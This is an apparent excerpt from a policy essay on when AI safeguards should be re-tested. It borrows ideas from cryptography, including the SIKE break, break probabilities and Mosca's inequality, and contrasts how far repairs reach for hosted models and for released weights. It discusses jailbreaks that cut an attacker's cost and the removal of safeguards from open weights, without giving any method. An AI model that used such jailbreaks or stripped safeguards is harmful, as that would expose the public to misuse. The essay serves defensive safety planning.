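The formula assumes that costs fall smoothly. SIKE lost around 85 bits of security in one month, or more than 120 years of progress at one bit every 18 months. No expiry date based on a trend could have accounted for this. The same applies to a published jailbreak, which could cut a novice's cost from $300,000 to $300 in an afternoon. That is about ten halvings, or 40 months of progress at the rate in the example.

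A company can allow for sudden breaks separately. If they occur at random, once every M months on average, the chance of at least one within t months is 1 − e^(−t/M). For M = 24, the chance of a break during a 12-month claim is about 39%. A company that wanted no more than a 10% chance of a break between tests would have to test about every two and a half months, however hard the safeguard was to break at the start.

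M is as uncertain as h, and a scheduled test may miss a jailbreak that people are sharing privately. Re-test triggers and a good reporting channel are therefore more useful against sudden breaks than a carefully calculated date. The date is still useful because it makes the company check the safeguard again even when nobody has reported anything.

### What a later repair can reach

Replacing a cipher protects only the messages people send afterwards. The physicist and cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as an inequality: if data must stay secret for x years, replacing the cipher takes y years, and attackers will have a quantum computer in z years, some data will be exposed whenever x + y > z. Suppose a company needs 15 years of secrecy and takes seven years to replace its cipher. The last message it sends under the old cipher must then stay secret until 22 years from now. If a quantum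 computer arrives in 14 years, that message will become readable eight years too soon, so the company would have needed to start the replacement earlier.

| What attackers can obtain | What a repair protects | How fast the repair can take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded encrypted messages | later messages | usually years |
| Access to a hosted model | later requests | hours if a replacement is ready, otherwise days or weeks |
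| Released model weights | later models | never, for copies people already have |

A company that hosts its model can switch to a prepared safeguard, or block a dangerous subject, within hours. Building a new safeguard takes longer. Fable 5 was out of general use for 19 days before Anthropic restored it with a new classifier. The delay inconvenienced customers but didn't help attackers, because no one could use the model with the old safeguard in the meantime. If a company had kept the model running while it worked on a fix, attackers would have had those 19 days to exploit the old safeguard.

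Released weights are much more like recorded messages. A developer can withdraw permission to use the model and ask websites to take it down, but it can't delete other people's copies. The AI Security Institute's August 2025 review of managing the risks of open-weight models still listed open problems alongside current methods.

According to MeriTalk, NIST warns that certain products can't update the code that checks software signatures after they leave the factory. If manufacturers expect such a product to stay in use for many years, they have to build in post-quantum signatures from the start. Similarly, a developer who plans to release a model's weights has to decide before release whether the model would be acceptably safe with its safeguards removed, because an expiry date can't make anyone stop using the model.
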